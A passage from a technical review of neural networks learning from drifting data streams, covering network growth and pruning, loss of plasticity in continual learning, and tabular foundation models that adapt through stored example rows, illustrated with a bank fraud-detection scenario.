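The robot's network already succeeded in 95.5% of 200 test episodes with one hidden layer, after 1,000 training episodes. Its success rate fell to 40.5% and then recovered to 97.5% by episode 2,000, when the method added a second layer. It peaked at 98.0% at episode 3,000, only one more success in 200 episodes than at episode 2,000. The network later grew to four layers and kept only 9.9% of the weights in its first three, and its success rate fell to 68% by episode 5,000. France and Daescu attribute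 that decline to the heavy pruning combined with reduced exploration. In a separate test of 100 episodes, the best version succeeded 94 times.

France and Daescu also compared their method with networks fixed at its maximum depth, using photographs, a video game and text for a small language model. They report smoother or lower loss curves for the growing networks, but no final accuracies. The photographs and the text came from fixed datasets, so those two comparisons cannot show how growth helps under drift. Pruning also left the growing networks with fewer active weights than the fixed ones.

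Elastic Online Deep Learning (EODL), the 2024 successor to hedge backpropagation, could make a deep network learn faster by reducing conflicts between its sub-networks, even when the concept needs no extra capacity.

### Noise, size and preset thresholds

Growth rules can respond to unpredictable data as if the network were underfitting. The gift-card scam doubled the lowest error that a network of any size could reach using the bank's one input. A method that adds units when errors rise might do so at once, and one that adds layers when the loss stalls could keep adding them until it reached a preset limit.

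Very accurate networks are especially likely to add a unit because of a single wrong label. Suppose LACE's average loss is 0.01 and a batch of 64 examples contains one with a wrong label, to which the network gives a probability of 1%. That example has a loss of 4.6 and raises the batch's average to about 0.08, eight times the usual level. With Tathe's default settings, this would add a unit. Requiring three high losses in a row, as Tathe also tried, would prevent this and still detect a lasting change.

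Just after a drift alarm is also a bad time to grow the network, because it has very few examples of the new concept, such as the 78 in the earlier DDM calculation. Adding one unit to the second hidden layer of the bank's network would add 66 weights, and a new layer of 64 units would add 4,160. The theory of learning under drift implies that a larger model needs a longer period of stable data. If drift is frequent and each alarm adds capacity, the network may grow just when it should stay small. Pruning limits its size only if the method can identify useless units.

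A bank that stores labelled payments could test whether its network needs to grow by training its current architecture and a larger one on the same recent payments, then comparing them on later ones. If the larger network is no better, the bank only needs to update the weights. This test takes more computation than checking a threshold and has to wait for labels, but it directly measures whether a larger network helps.

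Automatic growth does not remove the need for settings either. Autonomous Deep Learning has two significance levels, a similarity threshold and a step size for the voting weights. Ashfahani and Pratama used the same values on all nine streams, which is some evidence that these settings need little tuning. Grow-Prune-Freeze has several thresholds and separate waiting periods for growing, pruning and freezing. In the odour experiment, France and Daescu set the waiting period for growth to 1,000 episodes and the maximum depth to four layers. The network then grew at episodes 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 and stopped at four layers, so its depth may have depended more on these settings than on the difficulty of the task.

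## What long training on changing data does to a network

A network with enough units for a new concept may still learn it badly because of how earlier training changed its weights. Training on changing data can cause two problems that a frozen network doesn't have: catastrophic forgetting, which is the loss of earlier skills, and loss of plasticity, which is a decline in the ability to learn anything new.

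### Two different harms

Suppose the bank's network detects 80% of gift-card scams in March. The scammers then stop for six months while the network keeps training on other payments. If they return in September and the network detects only 30% of their scams, forgetting has lowered its detection rate by 50 percentage points. Forgetting a concept like this scam does harm only if the concept returns.

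Suppose a new scam appears in September, and the old network and one with random initial weights are both trained on the same 10,000 recent labelled payments. The old network then detects 40% of the new scams, while the other detects 60%. The old network has lost plasticity, which will make it perform worse on every new concept, whether or not old ones return.

Replay reduces forgetting but does not necessarily preserve plasticity. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained an 18-layer image classifier on five classes of photographs, then added five more at a time until there were 100. The network always trained on every class so far, so forgetting was unlikely. They compared it with a network that started from random weights at each stage. Earlier training helped up to about 40 classes, but by 100 classes the continuously trained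 network's accuracy was 5% lower than the restarted network's.

### Thousands of tasks in succession

The best-known experiment by Dohare and colleagues used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each task was to tell apart two of its 1,000 classes, such as cats and houses, which allows about half a million tasks. A convolutional network made 250 passes over 1,200 training images and then classified 200 test images. It kept its weights for the next task, except those in the output layer, which were reset to zero. The tasks were equally hard on average, so a lasting fall in accuracy meant the network was getting worse at learning.

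The network reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, its accuracy had dropped substantially at every learning rate, and it was at best slightly more accurate than a linear model.

Another of their experiments is closer to an ordinary data stream. The experimenters scrambled the pixels of 60,000 images of handwritten digits, all in the same way, and the network classified the images one at a time in a single pass. They then switched to a new scrambling without signalling the change to the network. Over 800 scramblings, accuracy rose at first and then fell steadily. It also fell when the scrambling changed only once every million images, so the decline does not depend on frequent changes.

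A simulated walking robot got worse even though its surroundings, including the friction between its feet and the floor, never changed. Its performance improved for about 3 million time steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps it failed in every episode. This is a less clear case of lost plasticity, because the robot also forgot a way of walking that had worked, and its own changing behaviour altered the data it learned from.

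### Replacing little-used units

Dohare and colleagues proposed a remedy called continual backpropagation, which occasionally gives a little-used hidden unit new random weights. To find such units, it keeps a running utility u for each hidden unit i:

$$u_i\leftarrow 0.99\,u_i+0.01\,|h_i|\sum_k|w_{ik}|.$$

Here h is the unit's output and the w's are its outgoing weights, which connect it to later units. Utility is low if the unit is rarely active or its outgoing weights are small. The method draws new incoming weights for the unit with the lowest utility and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so the new unit has no effect on predictions until training changes those weights. It also protects the new unit from replacement for a set number of updates. Replacements are rare. In the experiment with 100 classes, the method replaced about one of the last layer's 512 units every 200 updates.

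Continual backpropagation eliminated the loss of plasticity in that experiment and maintained accuracy over 5,000 of the two-class tasks. Two simpler methods also worked well on those tasks: L2 regularization, which pulls all weights towards zero, and Shrink and Perturb, which also adds a little random noise to them.

Restarting from random weights for every task would also preserve plasticity. On the two-class tasks, continual backpropagation's final accuracy was only slightly better than that of a restarted network. The main advantage of continual backpropagation was speed. On the 5,000th task, it reached its best accuracy after 10 passes over the data, compared with about 125 for a restarted network. Faster learning could matter a great deal for a stream whose concepts do not last long.

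However, the utility measure could lead the method to discard units that the bank still needs. Frauds arrive about once in 500 payments. With one update per payment, a unit that responds only to fraud would lose more than 99% of its utility between frauds (0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007), so the method might replace it because no fraud had occurred lately. A slower running average would help. Dohare and colleagues acknowledge that the measure uses only current data and that their method does not address forgetting.

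Several standard tools made the degradation worse on the scrambled digits. These included the Adam optimizer, normalization, and dropout, which switches off random units during training.

The remedies do not always work. When Prakash, He and colleagues (2026) repeated several of these tests in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, L2 regularization failed on the two-class ImageNet tasks, and continual backpropagation failed on the growing set of 100 classes, where it had previously worked completely. Differences in settings are a likely reason, since Dohare and colleagues had already found that L2 regularization and Shrink and Perturb helped only within a narrow range of settings.

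### Units that stop learning

A unit that replaces negative values with zero can learn only from examples that activate it. If its weighted sum is negative for every example, its output is always zero and so is the gradient for its incoming weights. Gradient steps then can't change those weights, and the unit is called "dead". On the scrambled digits, up to 25% of units died over 800 tasks at one learning rate.

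Dead units reduce the capacity of a fixed architecture. If a quarter of the units in each hidden layer of the bank's network died, 48 would remain per layer, and the network would work like one with 3,313 adjustable numbers instead of 5,441.

Units can also become redundant. Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2025), in *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World*, proved that gradient descent cannot separate units that have become exact duplicates. In the simplest case, two units have the same incoming and outgoing weights, so they produce the same output and receive the same gradient. Every step leaves them identical, and the pair can compute nothing that one unit could not. This is true for any data, so a new concept does not separate them. But drift can revive a dead unit if some of the new inputs activate it.

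Random noise breaks the symmetry between duplicate units. In one small network, a single step with noise 1% as large as the gradient began to separate them. Joudaki and colleagues created the duplicates deliberately, by widening a trained network, so these tests do not show how often duplicates form in ordinary training. Dropout also helped duplicates separate, yet it increased the loss of plasticity on the scrambled digits, so duplicate units cannot be the whole explanation for that loss.

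### Larger weights and flatter directions

Weights tend to grow during long training, and this can make each step less effective. Suppose a normalization step follows a layer, so that multiplying the layer's incoming weights w by a constant does not change the network's predictions. Doubling the weights then halves the gradient. The same step also changes a vector of twice the length by only half as much in relative terms. The relative change per step is therefore

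$$\frac{\lVert\Delta w\rVert}{\lVert w\rVert}=\frac{\eta\,\lVert\nabla_w L\rVert}{\lVert w\rVert}\;\propto\;\frac{\eta}{\lVert w\rVert^2}.$$

Doubling the weights has the same effect as dividing the learning rate by four. With Adam, whose steps depend much less on the size of the gradient, it is closer to halving the learning rate. On a drifting stream, a lower effective learning rate makes the network fall further behind the current concept.

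Prakash and colleagues argue that dead units, duplicated features and large weights are all aspects of one problem: at the start of a new task, the loss has almost no curvature in most directions. They measure curvature with the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. In a simplified network with squared error, the error e along direction q after K steps is

$$e_q(K)=(1-\eta\lambda_q)^K\,e_q(0),$$

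where λ is the curvature in that direction. With a learning rate of 0.01 and 1,000 steps, the results are as follows.

| Curvature λ | Error left after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004% |
| 0.1 | 37% |
| 0.01 | 90% |

If most of the error lies in flat directions, a network can learn little of a new concept in 1,000 steps. After 100,000 steps, even a direction with a curvature of 0.01 would have almost no error left. Losing curvature should do the most damage when concepts are short-lived or labels are scarce.

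On the two-class ImageNet tasks, the network had a broad range of curvatures at task 100, but most were close to zero by task 1,400. Accuracy was generally higher when more directions had substantial curvature. Prakash and colleagues propose combining L2 regularization with a reward for hidden activations that vary in many independent directions. The combination preserved plasticity in all four of their test environments, while the reward alone failed in all of them. This is good evidence for the combination, but weaker evidence that lost curvature is the main cause of plasticity loss, because L2 regularization also limits the size of the weights.

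A network can also score well on such measures and still be unable to learn a particular task. Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues constructed such a network in *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026). Its hidden activations span all but two of the possible directions, and the new task depends entirely on those two, so gradient descent makes no progress. A wide enough network with random weights, however, can remove nearly all of the loss in one step. Measures that ignore the labels cannot detect this difference. Wang and colleagues propose a measure that uses the strength and reliability of the gradient on the new task, and it was better at predicting which networks would learn most. The bank would have to wait for labels before it could calculate this measure.

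### When the data change gradually

Most experiments on plasticity switch abruptly between unrelated tasks. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, tested how much of the loss of plasticity comes from these abrupt switches. In one experiment, a four-layer network had to memorise random labels for images of digits, with new labels for each task. When the tasks switched abruptly, its accuracy on the training images fell from 100% to chance after 50 tasks.

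They then inserted intermediate stages between tasks, moving the target for each image from its old label to equal probabilities for all classes, and then to its new label. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect with 50 steps per transition and declined with only two, though less than with an abrupt switch. Results were similar for a small language model that learned a series of ciphers, where the share of examples from the new cipher rose step by step, as in gradual drift.

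Smooth change may not be the only reason for the improvement. Halfway through each transition in the digit experiment, the target was the same for every image, so the network had to unlearn its old answers before it learned new ones. This could have worked like a partial reset. But the cipher experiment had no such stage, so a partial reset cannot explain all of the improvement.

Liu and Mou also prove that gradient descent can follow a good solution through a long series of small changes. The proof assumes that each change only slightly stretches or rotates the loss surface, so an equally good solution always exists nearby. Under real drift, there may be no such solution. The gift-card scam, for example, raised the lowest error that any weights could achieve.

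Even slow change can cause a loss of plasticity. Another experiment by Dohare and colleagues tested virtual drift, changing the inputs by one binary feature at a time while the rule that produced the labels stayed fixed. The error of a small network still rose over the course of 3 million examples, with each of six common types of hidden unit. The network had only five hidden units and the true rule had 100, so the network could never fit the whole rule and had to keep adjusting its approximation as the inputs changed.

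Benchmarks with abrupt switches are useful for showing that a training method can lose plasticity and for comparing remedies quickly, but they are a poor guide to how soon a network would lose plasticity on a real stream. If the switches cause the loss, the bank's network would need 167 years to go through as many concepts as the 2,000 ImageNet tasks, even if payments changed completely every month. If training itself causes it, the relevant figure is the roughly 6 million gradient steps in those tasks, which the bank's network would take in five years at one step per payment.

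The bank could check its network by training a new one from random weights on recent payments and comparing the two on later payments. If the new network does better when both have trained on the same recent data, the old one has probably lost plasticity. A bank that already retrains from random weights every month avoids the problem.

### Scale in language models

Larger models lose plasticity later. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained eight language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting the tables that convert words to numbers. The models cycled through eight languages, training on 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of one language before moving to the next. After every cycle, the researchers trained a copy of each model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, which was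 not among the eight, measured how quickly its loss fell, and then discarded the copy.

The two smallest models began to learn Vietnamese more slowly right after the first cycle. The 83-million-parameter model improved until the seventh cycle, because experience with other languages helped, and only then got worse. All eight models eventually got worse. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues fitted a formula for the number of 5-billion-token tasks before the decline starts in a model with P parameters:

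$$T=1.3\times10^{-5}\,P^{0.8269}.$$

| Parameters | Predicted tasks before decline | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 4.5 | 23 billion | 4,500 |
| 314 million | 138 | 690 billion | 2,200 |
| 1 billion (extrapolated) | 360 | 1.8 trillion | 1,800 |

Doubling a model's size delays the decline by a factor of only about 1.8. If engineers increase training data in proportion to model size, larger models will reach the decline after a smaller fraction of their training. The formula rests on eight models, two of which fit it poorly, so the extrapolation is uncertain. It roughly agrees with Springer and colleagues' earlier finding that one-billion-parameter models became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens of training.

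The loss also occurred without any change in the data. Three of the smaller models were trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages, and they too eventually became slower at learning Vietnamese. The 27-million-parameter model fell below its initial learning speed after 475 billion tokens of the mixture, compared with 320 billion when the languages alternated, so abrupt switches seem to speed up the loss.

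These effects were small enough that differences between the training languages could obscure them. The measurements also compare each model with itself near the start of training, not with a randomly initialized one, so a model that has lost some plasticity might still learn Vietnamese much faster than a new model.

None of the usual explanations for the loss of plasticity fitted all the models. In the 53-million-parameter model, more than 95% of the units in one layer became nearly inactive. Of the three models that Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues examined closely, the 12-million-parameter model lost the most plasticity, but its share of inactive units stopped rising after the fifth cycle while its learning kept getting worse. In the 106-million-parameter model, the average weight shrank between the eighth and twentieth cycles while plasticity declined.

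### Depth and width at equal size

All eight language models had the same ratio of width to depth, so they provide no evidence about the best shape for a network. *Rethinking the Stability-Plasticity Trade-off in Continual Learning from an Architectural Perspective* (Lu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared shapes by varying depth and width while keeping the number of weights almost constant. Feedforward networks with about 1.9 million weights learned to recognise handwritten digits in five successive tasks.

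Accuracy on new tasks is the average accuracy on the newest task at each stage. Forgetting after k tasks is

$$F=\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{b=1}^{k-1}\big(a_b^*-a_b\big),$$

where a* is the network's best past accuracy on task b and a is its accuracy at the end. The layer counts include the output layer.

| Layers | Units per hidden layer | Accuracy on new tasks | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,050 | 79.23% | 26.78 points |
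| 4 | 800 | 84.20% | 42.10 points |
| 5 | 680 | 87.35% | 59.28 points |

The deeper networks did better on each new task but forgot far more. Subtracting forgetting from accuracy gives a rough estimate of each network's final accuracy on old tasks, about 52%, 42% and 28% from shallowest to deepest. On these figures, the shallowest network would be the best choice if old concepts return, and the deepest if they do not.

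The differences in forgetting are fairly convincing, but the differences in new-task accuracy are less so because results varied by about 4 to 5 points with the order of the tasks. All the networks also trained with Learning without Forgetting, a method that penalises changes in a network's answers on old tasks. This penalty may have held back the wide network more than the deep one, so the wide network was not necessarily less able to learn. Five tasks are also far too few to reveal the gradual decline that Dohare and colleagues observed over hundreds or thousands of tasks.

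The pattern was much weaker in larger image networks. Among networks with about 11 million weights, going from 10 to 18 layers raised accuracy on new tasks from 83.4% to 86.4% and forgetting from 33.2 to 35.8 points. Going from 18 to 26 layers changed both figures by less than 0.3 points, well within the variation between runs. In vision transformers, more than doubling the depth raised new-task accuracy by 0.6 points and forgetting by 1.0.

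Lu and colleagues use two networks to try to get both advantages. A deep, narrow network learns the new task first, then a shallow, wide one learns from its outputs and the true labels. This usually improved accuracy and reduced forgetting with fewer weights in total, but training took 1.4 to 1.8 times as long. Most of the benefit seems to come from having a second network, not from its shape. Removing the deep network lowered average accuracy by 2.6 points, while replacing it with another shallow, wide one lowered it by only 0.65.

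Dohare and colleagues compared networks with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 units in each of three hidden layers, and the narrowest lost the most plasticity over 150 scrambled-digit tasks. This does not necessarily contradict the idea that depth favours plasticity and width favours memory, because the widest network had about 2,000 times as many weights as the narrowest, and the benefit may come from size instead of width. Separating the two effects would require a long test of deep and wide networks of equal size.

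### How many layers to train

An engineer can also change how much of a network learns without changing its shape, as Grow-Prune-Freeze does when it freezes layers that have settled. Iordache, Burceanu and Dascalu (2026), in *Same Methods, Different Rankings*, tested whether the amount of the network being trained affects comparisons between methods that limit forgetting. They used an 18-layer image network with eight blocks of layers and trained either all eight blocks or only the last one, two, three or six. For each setting, they ranked five methods by final accuracy on five datasets, with 11 task orders each.

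Kendall's τ measures the agreement between two rankings, from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for opposite ones. Its average ranged from 0.49 on images of clothing to 0.79 on handwritten Japanese characters. The five methods form ten pairs, and changing the trainable depth reversed the order of about one pair in four on the clothing images and one in ten on the characters. The rankings differed most between the most restricted and the least restricted training.

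Some of these reversals may be due to chance, because several methods had similar average accuracy and results varied widely between task orders. Iordache and colleagues also used the same settings at every depth, so a method may have dropped in the rankings only because its settings didn't suit the new depth.

Forgetting and gradient size both generally increased with the number of trainable blocks. Freezing early layers is therefore a plausible way to protect old skills, but these experiments do not measure how well it would work in practice, because the network started from random weights and its frozen blocks had never learned anything. An engineer would normally freeze layers that earlier training had already made useful.

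## Adapting through stored examples with fixed weights

A tabular foundation model needs no training after deployment, unlike a network with some frozen layers, whose other layers must still be trained on the stream. It is a transformer, a network whose attention layers let each part of the input use information from the other parts, and it is pretrained on a huge number of tables. It predicts from labelled examples supplied with each query, so its operator can respond to drift by replacing the examples.

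### How stored rows set the prediction rule

TabFM, which Google Research released in June 2026, is a recent example. Kong and Das (2026) explain in *Introducing TabFM* that the network receives labelled rows together with the rows that need a prediction. It uses attention across columns and rows to relate the values, then compresses each row into a single vector. A second transformer compares these vectors and outputs the predictions. The whole process takes one forward pass and no gradient steps.

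Google pretrained TabFM on hundreds of millions of synthetic tables generated from structural causal models with random functions. The network therefore learned a general way to predict labels from examples rather than the rule behind any one table. An ordinary frozen network computes f_θ(x), while a tabular foundation model computes f_θ(x, D), where D is the set of stored rows. Replacing D changes how the model predicts a label from x, although θ, the depth and the width stay the same.

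A single simplified attention step can show this. Suppose the bank stores four gift-card payments, and the network gives stored payment i the attention

$$a_i=\frac{e^{-|x-x_i|/10}}{\sum_j e^{-|x-x_j|/10}},$$

where x is the amount of the new payment in euros. The predicted probability of fraud is the total attention on payments labelled as fraud. The number 10 stands in for the trained weights and never changes. A scam then begins, and the bank replaces its stored rows with four newer payments of the same amounts. The new payment is for €50 in both cases.

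| Stored amount | Attention | Label in the old rows | Label in the new rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| €20 | 0.06 | genuine | genuine |
| €40 | 0.44 | genuine | fraud |
| €60 | 0.44 | genuine | fraud |
| €80 | 0.06 | fraud | fraud |
| Predicted probability of fraud | | 0.06 | 0.94 |

If the bank kept both sets of rows, the prediction would be 0.50.

Real models do much more than take a weighted vote. In *Rethinking Tabular Foundation Models on Data Streams*, Verma, Nowak-Assis and colleagues (2026) tested a predictor that weights stored labels by similarity and age. Its mean accuracy on nine streams was 71.7%, compared with 86.9% for the foundation model TabFM. The gap may be partly because irrelevant inputs distort measures of similarity. In a separate test on a synthetic stream, such inputs distorted the predictions of a nearest-neighbour method but had little effect on those of foundation models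 with the same stored rows.

### Choosing which rows to keep

The simplest policy is first in, first out (FIFO), which keeps the B most recent labelled rows. If labels arrive d examples late, the share of stored rows that still come from the old concept n examples after an abrupt drift is

$$\rho_n=1-\frac{\min\{B,\max\{0,\,n-d\}\}}{B}.$$

If the store holds 1,000 rows and labels arrive immediately, 70% of the rows are out of date 300 examples after the drift, and none are out of date after 1,000 examples. The bank would receive 1,000 payments in about seven hours, but if labels took a month, about 100,000 more payments would arrive before the first payment from the new concept entered the store.

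FIFO also keeps too few examples of rare classes. The bank's latest 1,000 payments would include only about two frauds. *In-Context Learning of Evolving Data Streams with Tabular Foundational Models* (Lourenço, Gama and colleagues, 2025) presents DualFIFO, which could help. It keeps the latest 750 rows in a short-term store and moves older ones to a long-term store of 250. When the long-term store is full, DualFIFO drops the oldest row of the most common class there. At the bank, this store would settle at about 125 frauds and 125 genuine payments. The oldest frauds would date back almost three weeks and could mislead the model after real drift. Frauds would also make up almost 13% of all stored rows, so the model might overestimate the risk of every payment.

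Lourenço and colleagues tested DualFIFO with TabPFN, an earlier foundation model, on seven real streams. The combination averaged 82.8% accuracy, compared with 77.5% for the Adaptive Random Forest and 78.9% for Streaming Random Patches, another ensemble of Hoeffding trees. They did not report results for TabPFN with plain FIFO, so the experiment does not show whether the long-term store improved accuracy.

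*Bounded Context Management for Tabular Foundation Models on Stream Learning* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes CURE, which also divides its rows 750 to 250 but is more selective about the older ones. Once the long-term store is full, CURE adds a row only if the model's prediction for it was uncertain when it first arrived. To make room, CURE finds the two most similar rows in the most common class and removes the one less like recent examples of that class.

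Just after a drift, the entry rule may exclude useful examples of the new pattern. In the example above, the old rows led to an estimated 6% chance that the €50 payment was fraudulent. If it proved fraudulent, it would be valuable evidence of the new scam, but CURE might not keep it long term because the model had predicted with fairly high confidence that it was genuine. The payment would still spend its first 750 steps in the short-term store.

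Lee and colleagues compared CURE with DualFIFO using three foundation models on six streams each. CURE did better in 17 of the 18 comparisons, but its average lead across all 18 was only 0.36 points.

### Pretraining on tables that drift

Most of these models learn from synthetic tables in which every row follows the same rule. Just after a drift, however, the store contains rows from two concepts, and a model trained on single-rule tables may treat the contradictions as noise. *Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (Helli, Schnurr et al., 2024) addresses this by changing the pretraining data. Each table comes from a causal model in which the strength of some links varies over time. A second random causal model takes the time as input and determines these changes, so several links can shift together. The network also receives the time of each row.

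This lets the model extrapolate a trend before any labels from the new period arrive. In one synthetic test, the model received labelled data from four periods and correctly moved its decision boundary for the next three, while ordinary TabPFN mostly kept the old one. Across ten real datasets, its accuracy on later periods was 73.6%, compared with 71.2% for the strongest alternative. The gain was much larger on eight synthetic datasets, from 66.5% to 75.4%. Helli and colleagues attribute the larger gain partly to stronger shifts in the synthetic data and partly to the complexity of the real data.

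### The comparison on nine streams

In October 2026, Verma and colleagues compared four foundation models with tree ensembles, a nearest-neighbour method and systems that automatically search for a good learning pipeline. They tested each method prequentially on five real and four synthetic streams, with immediate labels and up to 1,000 stored rows. The table shows selected results.

| Method | Mean accuracy | Milliseconds per example |
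|---|---|---|
| TabFM with FIFO | 86.9% | 167 |
| TabICL with FIFO | 86.0% | 58 |
| TabICL with CURE | 85.7% | 87 |
| Drift-Resilient TabPFN with FIFO | 83.8% | 599 |
| EvoAutoML (evolving pipelines) | 81.0% | 37 |
| TabPFN with FIFO | 80.5% | 103 |
| TabPFN with DualFIFO | 80.4% | 127 |
| Streaming Random Patches | 80.3% | 8 |
| Adaptive Random Forest | 79.1% | 6 |
| SAM-kNN (nearest neighbours) | 75.5% | 0.5 |

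TabFM had the highest accuracy on eight of the nine streams. However, more than half of its lead over Streaming Random Patches came from two streams, Rialto and a smart-meter stream where the task is to identify which of ten households produced a day's electricity readings. On the other seven, its lead averaged 3.8 points. Nine streams are also too few for a firm statistical conclusion, since even a method that won on all nine would narrowly miss significance after correction for the number of comparisons.

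FIFO, which keeps the latest rows, did as well as the more elaborate stores. Verma and colleagues also varied the number of stored rows from 100 to 1,000 on two streams, and FIFO stayed within 0.6 points of CURE and DualFIFO each time. CURE's earlier wins over DualFIFO therefore don't show that it improves on FIFO.

The choice of model mattered more. TabICL has 27.6 million weights, only slightly more than TabPFN's 25.8 million, but scored 5.5 points higher. TabFM has 1.64 billion weights but scored only 0.9 points higher than TabICL. Pretraining and design therefore seem to matter at least as much as size.

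Drift-Resilient TabPFN beat ordinary TabPFN, which has the same architecture, by 3.3 points on average. This is some evidence that pretraining on drift helps, although the drift-resilient version also received the arrival time as an input. The drift-resilient version was slightly worse on several streams, and TabICL did better overall without pretraining on drift.

The results on the synthetic streams varied widely:

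| Type of drift | TabFM with FIFO | Adaptive Random Forest | Best method without a foundation model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt | 94.2% | 87.5% | 91.8% |
| Gradual | 89.4% | 89.0% | 89.0% |
| Incremental | 93.8% | 88.8% | 93.0% |
| Recurring | 78.9% | 73.8% | 74.3% |

TabFM's lead over the best alternative was only 0.4 points under gradual drift and 0.8 under incremental drift. On the gradual stream, all fourteen methods that learn from the inputs scored between 86.5% and 89.4%. On the incremental stream, SAM-kNN came close to TabFM, but the Adaptive Random Forest was 5 points behind, so Verma and colleagues' statement that these two streams "separate almost nobody" is true only of the gradual one. Each type of drift came from a different data generator, so the table cannot show which type suits foundation models best.

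After the first abrupt drift, the foundation models recovered quickly, but when the next drift began, the Adaptive Random Forest had not regained even the lowest accuracy level that Verma and colleagues tracked. A foundation model can use a new row as soon as it is stored, without waiting, as a tree must, for enough examples to justify a split.

### The cost of reading the rows again

TabFM is slow because it processes all the stored rows again for every prediction, even though only one row has changed. On a weather stream, a call with q queries took approximately

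$$t(q)=120+0.117\,q\ \text{milliseconds}.$$

A single query takes about 120 milliseconds, while 100 queries batched into one call take about 1.3 milliseconds each. However, batching makes some queries wait, and the stored rows get older in the meantime. With batches of 100, TabFM's accuracy on the smart-meter stream fell from 92.6% to 89.6%.

TabFM takes 167 milliseconds per example, so it can handle about six a second, while the bank receives a payment only every 26 seconds on average. At the cloud prices that Verma and colleagues cite, TabFM would cost the bank about $2.60 a month, compared with 7 cents for the Adaptive Random Forest. TabFM is therefore too slow only for much faster streams or when a decision cannot wait.

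### Old rows and late labels

Verma and colleagues also tested TabICL with FIFO while changing the stored rows less often. The model still made a prediction for every example.

| Stream | Refresh every example | Every 100 | Every 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart meters | 90.6% | 87.5% | 71.0% |
| Weather | 81.8% | 81.4% | 80.8% |
| Abrupt drift | 93.5% | 93.2% | 91.7% |
| Recurring drift | 76.7% | 76.4% | 73.7% |

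The weights and architecture stayed the same, so the 19.6-point loss on the smart-meter stream must come from older rows. If the ten households contribute equally, 1,000 rows cover about 100 days, which is long enough for electricity use to change with the season. Refreshing every 1,000 examples reduced the time per prediction by only 14%, because TabICL still had to process all the rows each time.

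In *Sparse Adaptation for In-Context Learning on Data Streams*, Neves, Lourenço and colleagues (2026) likewise found that, across 12 streams, the time between refreshes affected errors more than the number of rows did. Their method, SAIL, groups examples of each class into small clusters and refreshes the rows when the relative sizes of the clusters change or when ADWIN detects a change in the error rate. Relying on ADWIN alone gave poor accuracy.

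Like a longer training window, a larger store takes longer to clear of old examples after a drift. In one synthetic test by Verma and colleagues, TabFM took 60 examples to regain 90% of its earlier accuracy with a store of 50 rows, and 601 examples with a store of 1,000.

Label delay hurt every method that learns from the inputs. The table shows mean accuracy on the four streams Verma and colleagues used for this test.

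| Label delay | TabFM with FIFO | TabICL with CURE | Streaming Random Patches | Adaptive Random Forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | 85.6% | 79.2% | 77.3% |
| 100 examples | 85.0% | 83.9% | 77.6% | 75.6% |
| 1,000 examples | 75.9% | 75.8% | 69.2% | 67.8% |

TabFM lost 11 points at the longest delay, slightly more than the tree ensembles, but stayed ahead because it started higher. Most of its loss came from the smart-meter stream. On that stream, CURE beat FIFO by 4.1 points with the same model, so carefully chosen older rows can help when recent labels are missing. Drift-Resilient TabPFN lost 10.9 points on average, more than ordinary TabPFN's 8.3, so its ability to extrapolate did not protect it from the delay. A delay of 1,000 examples is far shorter than the bank's delay.

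### What the results mean for fixed networks

These experiments are good evidence that a network whose weights, depth and width never change can keep up with drift if its input includes recent labelled examples. This does not apply to an ordinary frozen network, which receives no such examples. The smart-meter results show that a foundation model also loses accuracy when the example rows in its input get old.

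A model with fixed weights cannot build up loss of plasticity, because it takes no gradient steps after deployment. It forgets an old concept only when that concept's rows leave the store, and restoring them would bring the concept back. It can also predict a new class once the store includes an example, although TabFM accepts at most ten classes.

The comparison did not include a deep network trained online, so it cannot show whether storing examples works better than gradient steps, hedge backpropagation or a growing network. The closest test was a one-time update of TabICL's weights on the first part of each of two streams, which barely changed its accuracy on the rest.

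The inputs were also small, with 3 to 96 features per example. A thousand labelled photographs or documents would be a far larger input. In every two-class stream, the less common class made up roughly 30% of the examples or more, so none had a class nearly as rare as fraud.

### Drift outside the pretraining range

Replacing the rows can only produce rules that the pretrained weights are able to infer from examples. Pretraining pushes the network towards a Bayesian prediction, which Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, write as

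$$p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,\varphi)\,p(\varphi\mid D)\,d\varphi.$$

Here φ is a possible data-generating process, and p(φ|D) is its probability given the stored rows. The mix of synthetic tables in pretraining determines the probability of each process before the model receives any rows. If pretraining effectively rules out a process, no number of stored rows can make it likely.

Suppose every pretraining table labels payments above some cutoff as fraud, apart from random errors. A bank's payments are spread evenly from €0 to €100, and a new scam makes all those between €40 and €60 fraudulent. The best single cutoff is €100, which labels every payment genuine and so gets 20% of them wrong. More rows would only strengthen the evidence for this cutoff over others. The same architecture might represent the correct rule with different weights, so the limit comes from pretraining rather than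 depth or width.

Real pretraining data are far more varied, but models still fail. Verma and colleagues pretrained small models on synthetic drifting sequences and tested one on the Electricity stream. It scored 60.2%, while repeating the last label scored 85.3% and the full TabICL model scored 94.4%. Fixed weights alone cannot explain the failure, since TabICL's weights were also fixed. The small model's size and narrower pretraining are possible causes.

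Nguyen and colleagues warn that foundation models can fail without any obvious sign when new inputs differ from the stored rows. In their tests on 14 datasets with such shifts, accuracy fell by more than 4.8 points on seven. Drift-Resilient TabPFN did not solve the problem, and its accuracy on the shifted data was 1.4 points lower on average. However, many of these shifts were not changes over time, so they matched its pretraining poorly. The stored rows also came from the original distribution, and replacing them with labelled rows from the new one might have prevented some of the losses.

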